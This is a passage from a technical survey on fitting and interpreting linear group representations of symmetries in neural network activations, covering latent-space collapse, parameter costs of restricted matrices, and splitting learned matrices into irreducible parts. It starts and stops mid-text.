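sends every point of that line to zero, so $\exp(tL)$ leaves the data exactly where they were. The discriminator finds no difference, and the loss looks excellent. The term that keeps $L$ away from zero doesn't help, because $L$ isn't zero. This happened on the reaction-diffusion data when Yang and colleagues used an ordinary linear layer at the end of the encoder. The latent vectors moved back and forth along a segment instead of around a circle.

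A plot shows the collapse in two dimensions. In higher dimensions, one can look for near-zero eigenvalues in the covariance of the latent vectors and check whether $\|Lz\|$ is tiny compared with $\|L\|\,\|z\|$ on the data. The remedy is to force the rows of the encoder's last weight matrix to be orthonormal, which makes the latent coordinates less likely to duplicate one another. This doesn't guarantee that the collapse is avoided, since the features entering that layer could lie on a line.

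**An off-center latent space.** Multiplying by a matrix leaves the origin fixed. If the latent vectors form a circle around $(1,1)$, rotating them about the origin moves the whole circle, so the discriminator can easily distinguish the rotated vectors from the originals, and the search misses the circle's symmetry. A clear ring or other regular shape whose mean is far from zero is a sign of this problem. Subtracting the mean of each batch before applying the matrices fixes it. This doesn't hide any linear symmetry, because a linear transformation that preserves the distribution also preserves its mean.

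Both checks also apply to activations. Activations seldom have zero mean, and they often occupy only part of their space, so a generator can vanish on all the data even without an encoder causing it.

Too few latent dimensions can also cause trouble. Yang and colleagues encoded images of a bookshelf, rotated in three dimensions, into a three-dimensional latent space. Their encoder mapped some quite different orientations to the same point, which they attribute to symmetries of the bookshelf. The argument about the rabbit suggests another cause. A three-dimensional vector can't specify a full orientation, so if the group acts by ordinary rotations, some orientations must share a point even for an object with no symmetry.

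### Recovering a rotation from neural recordings

The 2026 result closest to activations comes from biology. In *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, Efe and Ozakin (2026) start with vectors whose entries have no known order, like the activations of a layer with shuffled neurons. They assume each vector is a linear measurement of a signal on a hidden space, such as a circle or a grid, and try to recover that space from its translations.

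Their model has a linear embedding $E$, a filter $w$ and infinitesimal generators $L_j$ that are skew-symmetric and commute with each other. It computes a value for every position $t$ in the hidden space:

$$y(t) = w^\top \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j t_jL_j\Bigr)\,E\,x.$$

Training combines three goals. Shifting $y$ by one grid step should leave its distribution unchanged, values at different positions should share as little information as possible, and their joint entropy should be high. The entropy goal prevents the kind of collapse that occurs in LaLiGAN. Because $E$ is linear, one can also write the generators in the original coordinates as matrices $E^{+}L_jE$ that act on the data, where $E^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $E$.

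The model reconstructed images of handwritten digits, up to reflection, after a fixed shuffle of all the bits that encode their pixels. It also found a rotation in 110-dimensional vectors of neural firing rates. The rotation angle followed the orientation of the image the animal was viewing, although the model had no access to the images during training.

The method's theory assumes that translations are the only symmetries of the output's distribution. Gaussian data break this assumption, for the same reason that they mislead LieGAN. Even when the method works, the recovered angle has an arbitrary zero point and may run backward. Efe and Ozakin needed the known stimuli to establish that the angle was an image's orientation. A researcher who finds an unexpected rotation in a network's activations will also need known inputs to identify what the angle represents.

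## Parameter cost and what each saving does to interpretability

The matrix for an infinitesimal rotation of 110-dimensional vectors, such as the firing rates that Efe and Ozakin analyzed, has 5,995 free entries. For 4,096-dimensional activations, it has 8.4 million. Researchers reduce this count by restricting the matrix or by fitting it in a smaller space. Each restriction assumes something about the network, and the fitted matrix cannot be evidence for that assumption.

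### Counting dense matrices

A dense transformation matrix has $d^2$ entries, so representing a group with $s$ generators takes $sd^2$ parameters, however many elements the group has. Fitting every transformation separately, as Lenc and Vedaldi did, takes $d^2$ parameters for each element except the identity. Erdogan and Lucic point out that their method's parameter count doesn't grow with the size of the group, whereas group crosscoders need a dictionary block for every group element.

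| What training adjusts | Formula | $d = 256$ | $d = 1{,}024$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense matrix (enough for C4) | $d^2$ | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 16,777,216 |
| D4, one matrix per generator | $2d^2$ | 131,072 | 2,097,152 | 33,554,432 |
| D4, one matrix per element | $7d^2$ | 458,752 | 7,340,032 | 117,440,512 |
| A 256-unit layer that reads or produces a flattened matrix | $256d^2$ | 16.8 million | 268 million | 4.29 billion |

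The dense matrix in the first row is practical at all three widths. The largest has 16.8 million entries, which take up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. About 41,000 training pairs are enough to fit it, using the earlier estimate of ten pairs per dimension. A dense matrix becomes impractical when the activation is a whole grid of positions. For the first SwinV2 stage that Krey and colleagues read, it would take up 1.4 terabytes.

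Choosing fewer generators also saves parameters. Nine swaps of neighboring items generate S10, but so do one swap and a cyclic shift of all ten items, which reduces the parameter count from $9d^2$ to $2d^2$. But some neighbor swaps then take eleven factors instead of one, and errors build up with each factor.

### Does MatrixNet scale to activations?

Erdogan and Lucic object that methods such as MatrixNet scale poorly to activations with around a thousand entries, because they need orders of magnitude more parameters to output a matrix. This is true of two of MatrixNet's variants but not of the basic one.

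In the basic variant, the weight matrix $W$ has one column of $d^2$ numbers for each of the $s$ generators, or $sd^2$ in total, the same as fitting the matrices directly. MatrixNet-LN and MatrixNet-NL put a hidden layer in front, and each of its $h$ units needs a weight for every entry of the matrix, which adds $hd^2$ weights. The network that makes the final prediction feeds the flattened matrix into another wide layer, which adds a similar number. With 256 units and $d = 1{,}024$, each of these layers has 268 million weights.

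The braid experiments show the same pattern at a small scale. The basic variant has 42,507 parameters, and its two 14 by 14 matrices account for only 392 of them. The prediction network has the rest. In MatrixNet-LN, 13,056 parameters produce two 10 by 10 matrices, which have 200 entries between them. (These splits follow from the layer sizes in the paper and add up exactly to its totals.)

Someone fitting activations doesn't need the prediction network, because they can multiply the activation by the matrix and compare the result with the true activation. The hidden layer in front of the matrix is optional too. Laird and colleagues gave it 128 units for two generators, although two units could produce any pair of matrices. After training, one can pass each generator through the layer once, store the $s$ resulting matrices and delete the layer.

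The objection still has some merit because LN and NL satisfied the braid relation far better than the basic variant, and it is unclear whether the extra layer was the reason. But in the tasks MatrixNet was designed for, the user can choose a matrix size that suits the group. Laird and colleagues used sizes from 10 to 20 for finite groups. A product of five cyclic groups with 360,360 elements needed only ten dimensions, which is enough for one plane of rotation per cyclic group. With activations, the network under study determines the matrix size.

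#### The cost of the exponential

Computation grows faster than the number of parameters. Multiplying two $d \times d$ matrices takes about $d^3$ multiplications, or 1.07 billion at $d = 1{,}024$ and 68.7 billion at $d = 4{,}096$. Standard algorithms for the matrix exponential need roughly ten such products. Applying a matrix to a batch of $n$ activations takes only $nd^2$ multiplications, so with $d = 1{,}024$ and a batch of 128, computing the exponential takes about 80 times as many multiplications as applying it.

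Directly fitted matrices avoid this. To compute $M^3\psi(x)$, a program can multiply the vector by $M$ three times without forming $M^3$. Laird and colleagues added their relation penalties only once every ten batches, but such penalties can be estimated with less computation, without multiplying whole matrices together. If $v$ is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\|M^4v - v\|^2$ equals $\|M^4 - I\|_F^2$, so a few random vectors per batch give an unbiased estimate of the penalty.

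### What the group leaves free

If the matrix must satisfy $M^4 = I$, its $d^2$ entries are no longer independent. The matrix splits the space into a part it leaves unchanged, a part whose sign it flips, and a set of planes it rotates by 90 degrees. In the four-neuron example, these have dimensions 1, 1 and 2. With the same proportions and $d = 256$, 64 dimensions stay unchanged, 64 flip sign, and the other 128 form 64 planes.

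Every matrix of this kind has the form $M = TBT^{-1}$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix with these blocks and $T$ is any invertible matrix. $T$ has 65,536 entries, but different choices can give the same $M$. This happens exactly when they differ by a matrix that commutes with $B$, so the number of free dimensions in $M$ is 65,536 minus the number in the commuting matrices:

- On the unchanged part, any 64 by 64 matrix commutes with $B$, which gives $64^2 = 4{,}096$ dimensions.
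- The sign-flipping part gives another 4,096.
- Between any two of the planes, the commuting maps are the combinations $aI + bJ$, where $J$ is the quarter turn. That is two numbers for each of the $64^2$ pairs, or 8,192 in total.

The last count is easy to get wrong. The software in *WallpaperNet* (2026), a paper on networks with the symmetries of repeating patterns, computes the full set of commuting maps for this reason, instead of assuming one number per pair of matching parts. The commuting matrices have 16,384 dimensions altogether, which leaves

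$$65{,}536 - 16{,}384 = 49{,}152$$

free dimensions for $M$. If $M$ must also be orthogonal, the same argument starts from the 32,640 dimensions of orthogonal matrices and subtracts $2{,}016 + 2{,}016 + 4{,}096 = 8{,}128$, which leaves 24,512.

The group law therefore removes only a quarter of the free dimensions. For any finite group $G$ whose irreducible parts have these natural proportions, the number of free dimensions is $d^2(1 - 1/|G|)$. For D4 at $d = 256$, the two matrices share 57,344 free dimensions, whereas fitting them separately requires 131,072 entries. An exact representation of a finite group with given irreducible parts has fewer than $d^2$ free dimensions, however many generators the group has.

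Other proportions give quite different numbers. If 226 of the 256 dimensions stay unchanged, 10 flip sign and 20 form planes, there are only 14,160 degrees of freedom. In every case, the proportions determine the eigenvalues. All the remaining freedom is in where each part lies in activation space, which an exact fit learns from the data.

### Cheaper matrices and their assumptions

The next table gives the cost per generator of several restricted forms. The rank, number of retained dimensions, block size and sparsity are illustrative.

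| Restriction | Formula | $d = 256$ | $d = 1{,}024$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $d(d-1)/2$ | 32,640 | 523,776 | 8,386,560 |
| Projection to $k = 64$ dimensions | $dk + k^2$ | 20,480 | 69,632 | 266,240 |
| Identity plus rank $r = 16$ | $2dr$ | 8,192 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Blocks of size $b = 8$ | $db$ | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Five non-zero entries per row | $5d$ | 1,280 | 5,120 | 20,480 |
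| Fixed in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

#### Orthogonal matrices

Orthogonality halves the number of parameters and makes the matrix easier to interpret. All eigenvalues have absolute value 1, so repeated application can't stretch or shrink an activation, and feature directions and linear probes transform in the same way. Requiring orthogonality assumes that the transformation preserves lengths and angles in activation space, which the group law doesn't imply. For example, if one of the four edge neurons had its output doubled, the matrix $M$ for the quarter turn would still satisfy $M^4 = I$ but would not be orthogonal.

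A change of coordinates can remove the problem. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\psi(x)\psi(x)^\top$ over a data set that contains every input's full orbit. Transforming the inputs only reorders these activations, so an exact matrix $M$ satisfies $M\Sigma M^\top = \Sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then $\Sigma^{-1/2}M\Sigma^{1/2}$ is orthogonal. One can therefore rescale the activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, fit an orthogonal matrix to the result and convert that matrix back to the original coordinates. However, the rescaling changes how much each error counts in the fit. Yao and colleagues note that a linear change of coordinates preserves every squared error only if it is orthogonal, and this one usually isn't. It gives every direction equal weight, including those in which the activations barely vary.

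#### Identity plus low rank

If a transformation changes only a few directions, one can write

$$M = I + UV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ columns each. The assumption is that at least $d - r$ independent linear measurements of the activation stay exactly the same. This seems reasonable for the vision transformer of Erdogan and Lucic, where predicting no change already explained 95% of the variance. It is wrong for a layer made of groups like the four edge neurons, where $M - I$ has rank $3d/4$. At that rank, $U$ and $V$ have more entries than a dense matrix.

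The group law becomes cheap to check in this form. With $B = I + V^\top U$, an $r \times r$ matrix, multiplying out gives

$$M^4 - I = U(I + B + B^2 + B^3)V^\top.$$

If $U$ and $V$ each have linearly independent columns, then $M^4 = I$ exactly when the bracket is zero. For $r = 16$, checking this takes a few products of 16 by 16 matrices, whatever the width of the layer.

Such a matrix is easy to interpret because $U$ lists the directions in which activations can change. But everything else is invariant because of the choice of $r$. Before reporting this invariance as a finding, one should increase $r$ and check whether the held-out error falls.

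#### Projection to fewer dimensions

Another approach projects the activations to $k$ dimensions, usually their largest principal components, and fits a $k \times k$ matrix there. This requires more than keeping most of the variance. Write the activation as a retained part $u$ and a discarded part $v$. A linear transformation of the full activation has four blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\ v'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}A & C\\ D & E\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\end{pmatrix}.$$

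The new retained part is $u' = Au + Cv$. If $C$ is zero, $A$ predicts $u'$ exactly. Otherwise, $u'$ depends on $v$, which the projection has discarded. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, proves that an exact linear operator on the retained part exists only if the transformation maps discarded directions to discarded directions. The block $D$, which moves retained information into the discarded part, doesn't affect whether such an operator exists.

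Suppose a quarter turn sends $(u, v)$ to $(-v, u)$, and the projection keeps only $u$. If $u$ and $v$ are independent, the new value $-v$ can't be predicted from $u$. The best linear prediction is then zero, which only halves the identity baseline's squared error if the variances are equal.

Sun also found that the size of $C$ matters much more than the number of dimensions kept. In trained linear networks, the score of the best operator correlated at $-0.97$ with the size of $C$ relative to $A - I$, but at only $0.50$ with the effective number of retained dimensions. In pretrained vision networks, a formula based on this ratio overestimated the score by 0.40 to 0.65 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the formula explains the mechanism without predicting the loss.

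Principal components can satisfy the condition. If $M$ is orthogonal and the data contain full orbits, $M$ commutes with the covariance matrix, so it maps the set of directions with a given variance to itself. The two directions of a rotating plane then have equal variance, and a cutoff between them splits the plane, as in the example. The cutoff should therefore fall at a clear drop in variance. Keeping too many dimensions is safer than keeping too few. When Yang and colleagues gave their reaction-diffusion model three latent dimensions instead of two, it still learned a rotation, and the data lay near a tilted circle.

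#### Blocks

For a finite group, some change of coordinates puts all the transformation matrices in block-diagonal form, with blocks no larger than the group's largest irreducible representation. Under C4, blocks of size 1 and 2 are enough, which reduces the number of parameters from $d^2$ to at most $2d$. But these coordinates seldom match the individual neurons of an existing network. A model that trains its own encoder can learn suitable coordinates, as Keurti and colleagues' model did. With frozen activations, learning the change of coordinates again takes $d^2$ parameters.

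If the blocks are too small, the network can't learn the correct representation. On S10, using five 2 by 2 blocks reduced the whole MatrixNet from 343,968 parameters to 82,960, but matrices of that form can't represent S10 faithfully.

Imposed blocks need not correspond to separate properties of the input either. Yang and colleagues trained LaLiGAN on signals with a rectangular bump and a triangular bump that shift independently, and gave it two latent planes with a fixed rotation in each. Rotating the first plane shifted the rectangular bump, but rotating the second shifted both, so it would have been wrong to label the second plane "position of the triangle". Independent shifts form a two-parameter group, and shifting both bumps together is as good a generator as shifting the triangle alone.

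#### Sparse and convolutional maps

Limiting each row to five entries, as Lenc and Vedaldi did for HOG, makes it easy to see which neurons take over from which, but it assumes that individual neurons are the right units.

The largest saving comes from using the same matrix at every position of an image. For the SwinV2 stage mentioned above, this reduces the number of entries from 348 billion to 65,536, a factor of about 5.3 million. Letting each position also depend on its eight neighbors would raise the number to 589,824. Sharing the matrix assumes that a transformation changes the channels in the same way everywhere, which is false for changes such as covering part of an image.

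### A group representation fixed in advance

One can also fix the matrices and train the network to fit them. Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (first titled *Parameter-free approximate equivariance*), use the *regular representation*. It has one coordinate per group element, and each transformation permutes the coordinates in the same way as it permutes the elements. For C4 this is the cyclic shift of the four-neuron example. They fill the activation with as many copies as fit, leave the remaining coordinates unchanged, and add a penalty to the training loss:

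$$\lambda\,\|\psi(gx) - \rho(g)\psi(x)\|^2.$$

The matrices add no learned parameters, since the encoder itself adapts to make them correct.

Their reason for this choice starts from the activations in one orbit. If the $|G|$ activations are linearly independent, an exact group representation can only permute them, so on their span it is a copy of the regular representation. For approximate equivariance with error at most $\varepsilon$, they prove that the matrices differ from such a copy by no more than

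$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|G|}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the orbit's activations. They also prove that for smooth networks trained by gradient descent from a random start, independence holds with probability 1 unless the architecture rules it out.

This guarantee is weak for a nearly invariant layer, where the activations in an orbit almost coincide, so $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny and the bound can be too large to be useful. The orientation may still be readable. In a network trained with a penalty for changing its activations when a digit rotated, a linear probe identified with 60.6% accuracy which of four rotations had been applied, compared with 25% by chance.

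Ali and colleagues also let networks learn the matrices jointly with the encoder. They write that the learned matrices consisted entirely of copies of the regular representation, but their tables show exceptions. For a group of two elements acting on eight dimensions, three of five runs gave four dimensions that flip sign and four that don't, while the other two gave three that flip and five that don't. For C4 on 16 dimensions, three of five runs had exactly equal shares of each type.

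They then fixed the matrices and tested the method on images with two handwritten digits, each transformed independently. The table shows accuracy, with parameter counts for the specialized networks in brackets. All the other models had about 30,000 parameters.

| Group | Ordinary network | Penalty for any change | Regular representation | Best specialized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.903 (80,000) |
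| C4 | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.915 | 0.914 (120,000) |
| D4 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.842 (1.23 million) |

The result for D4 is the strongest. For C4, the difference from the best specialized network is well within the variation between runs. One specialized network predicted the motion of smoke slightly better than the method did, but it had more than 12 times as many parameters. The method failed on scans of organs, where orientation helps to identify the organ. Its accuracy was 0.642, compared with 0.920 for an ordinary network. Most of that loss came from adding rotated scans to the training data, since an ordinary network trained on them scored 0.632.

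A fixed matrix helps interpretability because its effect is known. But the penalty put that structure into the network, so finding it there afterward shows only that training worked. Analyzing an existing network requires learning how its activations relate to the fixed matrices. Sun did this for color by training a small encoder on frozen vision features. Changing an object's hue by some angle rotates one plane of the encoder's output by that angle and another by twice as much. Neither rotation is fitted, so the learned parameters are in the encoder. It recovered the hue of unseen shapes with a median error of 3.4 degrees.

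### Does a latent space make the symmetry harder to interpret?

LaLiGAN describes the symmetry of its 10,000-dimensional chemical system with a 2 by 2 matrix in a latent space, whereas a dense matrix on the original data would have 100 million entries. Erdogan and Lucic object that such latent spaces make a symmetry harder to interpret because they move it further from the activations. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) argues nearly the opposite: acting on all of the data is resource-intensive, hard to interpret and sensitive to irrelevant variation, while a latent space can isolate what changes.

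The second paper aims to transform images, and a latent space that separates pose from everything else helps with that. Erdogan and Lucic instead want to explain the activations of an existing network, whose later layers take those activations as input, not the output of a separate encoder.

The saving is also smaller than it looks because the encoder and decoder have parameters too. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units each and 64 latent dimensions, they need 2.2 million weights for activations with $d = 1{,}024$, about twice as many as the dense matrix they were meant to avoid.

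The objection doesn't apply to linear projections. Let $P$ be a $k \times d$ matrix with orthonormal rows, and $A$ the matrix fitted in the $k$-dimensional space. Then

$$M = P^\top A P + (I - P^\top P)$$

is a $d \times d$ matrix that acts like $A$ on the retained directions and leaves the others unchanged. Because $PP^\top = I$, multiplying two such matrices multiplies the small ones inside them. If $A^4 = I$, then $M^4 = I$ exactly. An eigenvector $q$ of $A$ becomes the eigenvector $P^\top q$ of $M$, and one can compare it with feature directions, or add it to an activation and run the rest of the network. What the projection can't restore is information about the discarded directions. $M$ treats them as invariant by convention, so its error there is the same as the identity baseline's.

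A nonlinear encoder $E$ with decoder $D$ gives the map $a \mapsto D(A\,E(a))$, which in general no matrix can reproduce. Consider again the four edge neurons, with neuron 2 reporting the cube of its match. An encoder can take the cube root of that entry, apply the cyclic shift and cube the new second entry:

$$(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4) \;\mapsto\; (a_4,\ a_1^3,\ a_2^{1/3},\ a_3).$$

Four applications return the original activation, so the group law holds exactly. But a small increase in $a_1$ changes the new second entry by $3a_1^2$ times that increase, which is 2.43 times at $a_1 = 0.9$ and 0.03 times at $a_1 = 0.1$. The effect of the turn on a feature direction therefore depends on the image. The linear representation hypothesis with symmetries also requires that one can transform the features of an activation separately and add up the results, which isn't possible here because the map doesn't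 preserve sums.

In this example the network transforms nonlinearly, and the encoder describes it better than any matrix could. The derivative of the whole map, $J_D\,A\,J_E$, still gives a matrix at each input $a$, with $J_E$ taken at $a$ and $J_D$ at $A\,E(a)$. If these derivatives are nearly the same for all inputs, a single matrix would have been enough without the encoder.

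## Reading a learned matrix by splitting it into irreducible parts

A transformation matrix for 256-dimensional activations has 65,536 entries, and renumbering the network's neurons can move nearly all of them. Renumbering doesn't change how many directions the matrix leaves alone, how many it flips, or how many planes it rotates and by what angle. These directions and planes are the matrix's irreducible parts. For a cyclic group, the eigenvalues give them directly, while groups whose elements don't commute require a little more calculation.

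### Eigenvalues for a cyclic group

Suppose $M^n = I$ and $Mv = \lambda v$ for some nonzero $v$. Then $v = M^n v = \lambda^n v$, so $\lambda^n = 1$. The solutions are the $n$th *roots of unity*, $e^{2\pi i k/n}$ for $k = 0, \dots, n-1$, which are spaced evenly around the unit circle. For quarter turns, $n = 4$ and the roots are $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$.

$M$ leaves eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 unchanged and flips the sign of those with eigenvalue $-1$. The other eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs because $M$ is real. Each pair $e^{\pm 2\pi i k/n}$ corresponds to a plane that $M$ rotates by $360k/n$ degrees, possibly with some skew if $M$ isn't orthogonal. The number $k$ is the plane's *frequency*.

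Fitted eigenvalues miss these values, and the kind of miss is informative.

- **Size below 1.** Take a direction that the fit predicts only from itself, with the same variance before and after the turn. The best factor is then the correlation between the two values, and its square is the share of variance explained. A factor of $-0.9$ explains 81%, but a factor of 0.5 explains only 25%. The nearest fourth root of unity to 0.5 is 1, yet it would be wrong to call that direction invariant.
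- **Size above 1.** Plain least squares can't produce this if the data contain every input's full orbit, because the fitted matrix then never lengthens a vector after the rescaling by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ described earlier. An eigenvalue of 1.02 therefore points to incomplete orbits or another fitting method.
- **Size near 1 but the wrong angle.** The matrix predicts one step well, yet $n$ steps don't lead back to the start. Full orbits rule this out too, so either the orbits are incomplete or the transformation doesn't have the assumed order.

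A fit to pure noise also has nonzero eigenvalues. If the two sets of activations are unrelated Gaussian vectors with equal variance in every direction, the eigenvalues of the fit fill a disc of radius about $\sqrt{d/(n_{\text{pairs}}-d)}$, which is one third with ten pairs per dimension. For real activations, one can estimate the spread due to noise by shuffling which centered activations are paired and refitting.

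### Counting the parts with traces

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues. If $m_k$ is the number of eigenvalues equal to $\omega^k$, with $\omega = e^{2\pi i/n}$, then

$$\operatorname{tr}(M^p) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} m_k\,\omega^{kp}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m_k = \frac1n\sum_{p=0}^{n-1}\omega^{-kp}\operatorname{tr}(M^p).$$

In the four-neuron example, a turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves every neuron's value, so $M$, $M^2$ and $M^3$ have only zeros on the diagonal and their traces are zero. Only $\operatorname{tr}(I) = 4$ contributes to $m_k$, so every $m_k$ equals 1. The 90-degree turn therefore leaves one direction unchanged, flips the sign of another and rotates one plane.

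Averages of the same powers project an activation onto each part:

$$P_{\text{same}} = \tfrac14(I+M+M^2+M^3),\qquad P_{\text{flip}} = \tfrac14(I-M+M^2-M^3),\qquad P_{\text{plane}} = \tfrac12(I-M^2).$$

Applied to the activation $(0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.1)$, they give

$$0.3\,(1,1,1,1)\;+\;0.15\,(1,-1,1,-1)\;+\;(0.45,\,0.05,\,-0.45,\,-0.05).$$

A quarter turn keeps the coefficient 0.3, changes 0.15 to $-0.15$, and turns the remaining vector into $(-0.05, 0.45, 0.05, -0.45)$. The three parts then add up to $(0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0)$, as before. The 0.3 measures how much edge the image contains. The 0.15 compares edges whose bright side faces up or down with those whose bright side faces left or right. In the plane, the coordinates $(a_1-a_3,\ a_2-a_4)$ point toward the bright side. The quarter turn changes them from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(-0.1, 0.9)$, so their angle goes from about 6 to 96 degrees and their length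 stays the same.

Like the eigenvalues, these counts don't depend on the coordinates.

These counts can be misleading for a fitted matrix. An eigenvalue of zero adds 1 to $\operatorname{tr}(M^0)$ and nothing to the other traces, so it adds a quarter to each of the four counts. For 256-dimensional activations, a zero matrix, which predicts nothing, would give counts of 64 each, the same equal shares as the regular representation. Anyone who finds equal counts should check the sizes of the eigenvalues before reporting the counts.

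### Groups whose elements don't commute

In D4 the flip and the quarter turn have no common eigenvector in the rotating plane, so the eigenvalues of one matrix can't describe the whole group. The counting formula still works with a small change. The *character* $\chi_\rho(g)$ of a group representation is the trace of $\rho(g)$, and the number of copies of an irreducible representation $\rho$ among matrices $A_g$ is

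$$m_\rho = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\overline{\chi_\rho(g)}\,\operatorname{tr}(A_g).$$

(This holds for representations that stay irreducible over the complex numbers. The rotating plane of C4 splits into two one-dimensional parts, one for $i$ and one for $-i$.) For the four neurons under D4, the trace is 4 for the identity, 2 for the two flips that keep two neurons in place, and 0 for the other five elements. The two-dimensional irreducible representation of D4 has trace 2 at the identity, $-2$ at the half turn and 0 elsewhere. This representation therefore appears $(2\cdot4 - 2\cdot0)/8 = 1$ time.

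To find the subspaces themselves, start with matrices that satisfy the group's relations closely.

1. **Make the matrices orthogonal.** Compute $S = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g A_g^\top A_g$ and replace each $A_g$ with $Q_g = S^{1/2}A_gS^{-1/2}$. Since $A_h^\top S A_h = S$ for every $h$, each $Q_h$ is orthogonal.
2. **Average a random symmetric matrix.** Draw a random symmetric $R$ and compute $\bar R = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g Q_g R\,Q_g^\top$.
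3. **Take the eigenspaces of $\bar R$.** With probability 1, each of them is a single irreducible part. Multiplying its vectors by $S^{-1/2}$ returns them to the original coordinates.

The method works because $\bar R$ commutes with every $Q_h$. If $\bar Rv = \mu v$, then $\bar R Q_hv = Q_h\bar Rv = \mu Q_hv$, so the group maps each eigenspace to itself. An eigenspace could still contain two irreducible parts if they shared an eigenvalue, but with a random $R$ this has probability zero.

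For the four neurons, $\bar R$ has $c_0$ on the diagonal, $c_1$ between neighboring orientations and $c_2$ between opposite ones. With $c_0 = 1$, $c_1 = 0.3$ and $c_2 = -0.2$, the eigenvalues are 1.4 for $(1,1,1,1)$, 0.2 for $(1,-1,1,-1)$, and 1.2 twice, for the plane. Only the repetition of 1.2 matters, because it shows that the plane's two dimensions belong together.

In fitted matrices, eigenvalues that should be equal differ slightly, so one has to decide which belong together. The averaging takes two matrix products per group element, which is trivial for D4 but not for S10, which has 3.6 million elements. For a large group, one can repeatedly replace $R$ with the average of $R$ and the matrices $Q_sRQ_s^\top$, where $s$ runs over the group generators. This converges to $\bar R$.

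### Why repeated parts have no basis of their own

Real layers have far more dimensions than the group has kinds of irreducible part, so most kinds appear many times. *Schur's lemma* describes how this repetition affects the splitting. If $Q_g$ and $Q'_g$ are irreducible representations and $T$ is a matrix with $TQ_g = Q'_gT$ for every $g$, then $T$ is either zero or invertible. (If $T$ sends a vector $v$ to zero, it also sends $Q_gv$ to zero, because $TQ_gv = Q'_gTv = 0$. Since $Q_g$ is irreducible, $T$ must send either every vector or only the zero vector to zero. A similar argument applies to the set of outputs of $T$.) If the two representations are identical and complex, $T$ is a multiple of the identity.

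A matrix that commutes with the group has only zeros between parts of different kinds, so it never mixes them. If the data contain full orbits, the coordinates of parts of different kinds are also uncorrelated, which gives another check on a fit.

Irreducible parts of the same kind can be combined into other parts of that kind, so the split between them isn't unique. Suppose a layer has four neurons for coarse edges and four for fine edges. The total amount of coarse edge, $s_c$, and the total amount of fine edge, $s_f$, don't change when the image turns. But $s_c + s_f$ and $s_c - s_f$ don't change either, so the transformation matrix gives no basis for choosing one pair over the other. Similarly, combining the two rotating planes in any proportion, even after turning one relative to the other, gives another plane that turns by 90 degrees.

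The random matrix $R$ determines which of these splittings the averaging procedure picks. Running the procedure twice with different choices of $R$ shows which parts repeat, because a part that occurs only once is the same in both runs, while the copies of a repeated part get mixed together differently.

The matrix determines the whole subspace occupied by all copies of one kind of irreducible part. Under C4 there are at most three such subspaces, however wide the layer is. A statement such as "direction 17 of the unchanging part encodes color" may be true, but supporting it requires evidence about which inputs activate that direction, which the transformation matrix doesn't provide.

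### A learned version: the Neural Fourier Transform

The ordinary Fourier transform is an example of such a splitting. Shifting a signal multiplies the coefficient of each frequency by a complex number, so each frequency is an irreducible part. Koyama, Fukumizu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Fourier Transform*, extend this to data on which the transformation isn't linear, such as a scene that shifts behind a fisheye lens. They train an encoder $\Phi$ and a decoder $\Psi$ so that

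$$\Phi(gx) = M(g)\Phi(x), \qquad \Psi(\Phi(x)) = x,$$

and then look for one change of coordinates $P$ that makes $PM(g)P^{-1}$ block-diagonal for every $g$.

In the least supervised setting, the training data are sequences of three frames with the same unknown transformation between neighboring frames. The encoder maps each frame to an $a \times m$ matrix, or $m$ vectors that should all transform by the same $a \times a$ matrix. The first two frames are then enough for a least-squares estimate of that matrix, $M^* = \Phi(x_1)\Phi(x_0)^{+}$, where $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse. Training minimizes the error in predicting the third frame as $\Psi(M^*\Phi(x_1))$. Each sequence can have its own $M^*$, and the loss doesn't force sequences with the same transformation to share one. For the final change of coordinates, the paper refers to an algorithm by Maehara and Murota that controls the error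 when matrices only approximately share a block form.

The main test used 128-point signals, each a sum of seven cosines, two of them at a tenth of the usual strength. Cubing the time variable distorted the signals so that an ordinary Fourier transform no longer showed the frequencies. With $a = 10$, the encoding had room for five rotating planes. Koyama and colleagues compared the traces of each learned block with the characters of the known frequencies. The blocks matched the five strong frequencies (8, 15, 22, 40 and 45) but not the two weak ones. In 100 repetitions with randomly chosen frequencies, the false-negative rate was 3.5% and the false-positive rate was 2.2%.

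The method works better when it is given more information about the group. In a compression test on similar signals, the reconstruction error was 0.000036 when the method was given the exact shift, 0.020 when it was given only the block structure, and 8.1 for an ordinary Fourier transform restricted to the same range of frequencies. On images of rotating objects, the frequency-zero part held properties such as color, and the frequency-one part held the orientation.

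The paper also argues that any two invertible encodings that transform linearly contain the same irreducible parts. This seems to need a further condition. The encodings $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(\cos2\theta, \sin2\theta, \cos3\theta, \sin3\theta)$ both determine the angle $\theta$ and transform linearly, but the first has frequency 1 and the second has frequencies 2 and 3. Frequencies found this way may therefore depend partly on the encoder. When the activations come from an existing network, the encoding is already fixed, so the frequencies are properties of that network.

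### Networks trained to multiply group elements

For a network trained on a group's multiplication table, the irreducible representations are known beforehand. The network takes two elements $a$ and $b$ and assigns a score, or *logit*, to every element $c$. The correct answer is $c = ab$.

#### The claim that these networks use irreducible representations

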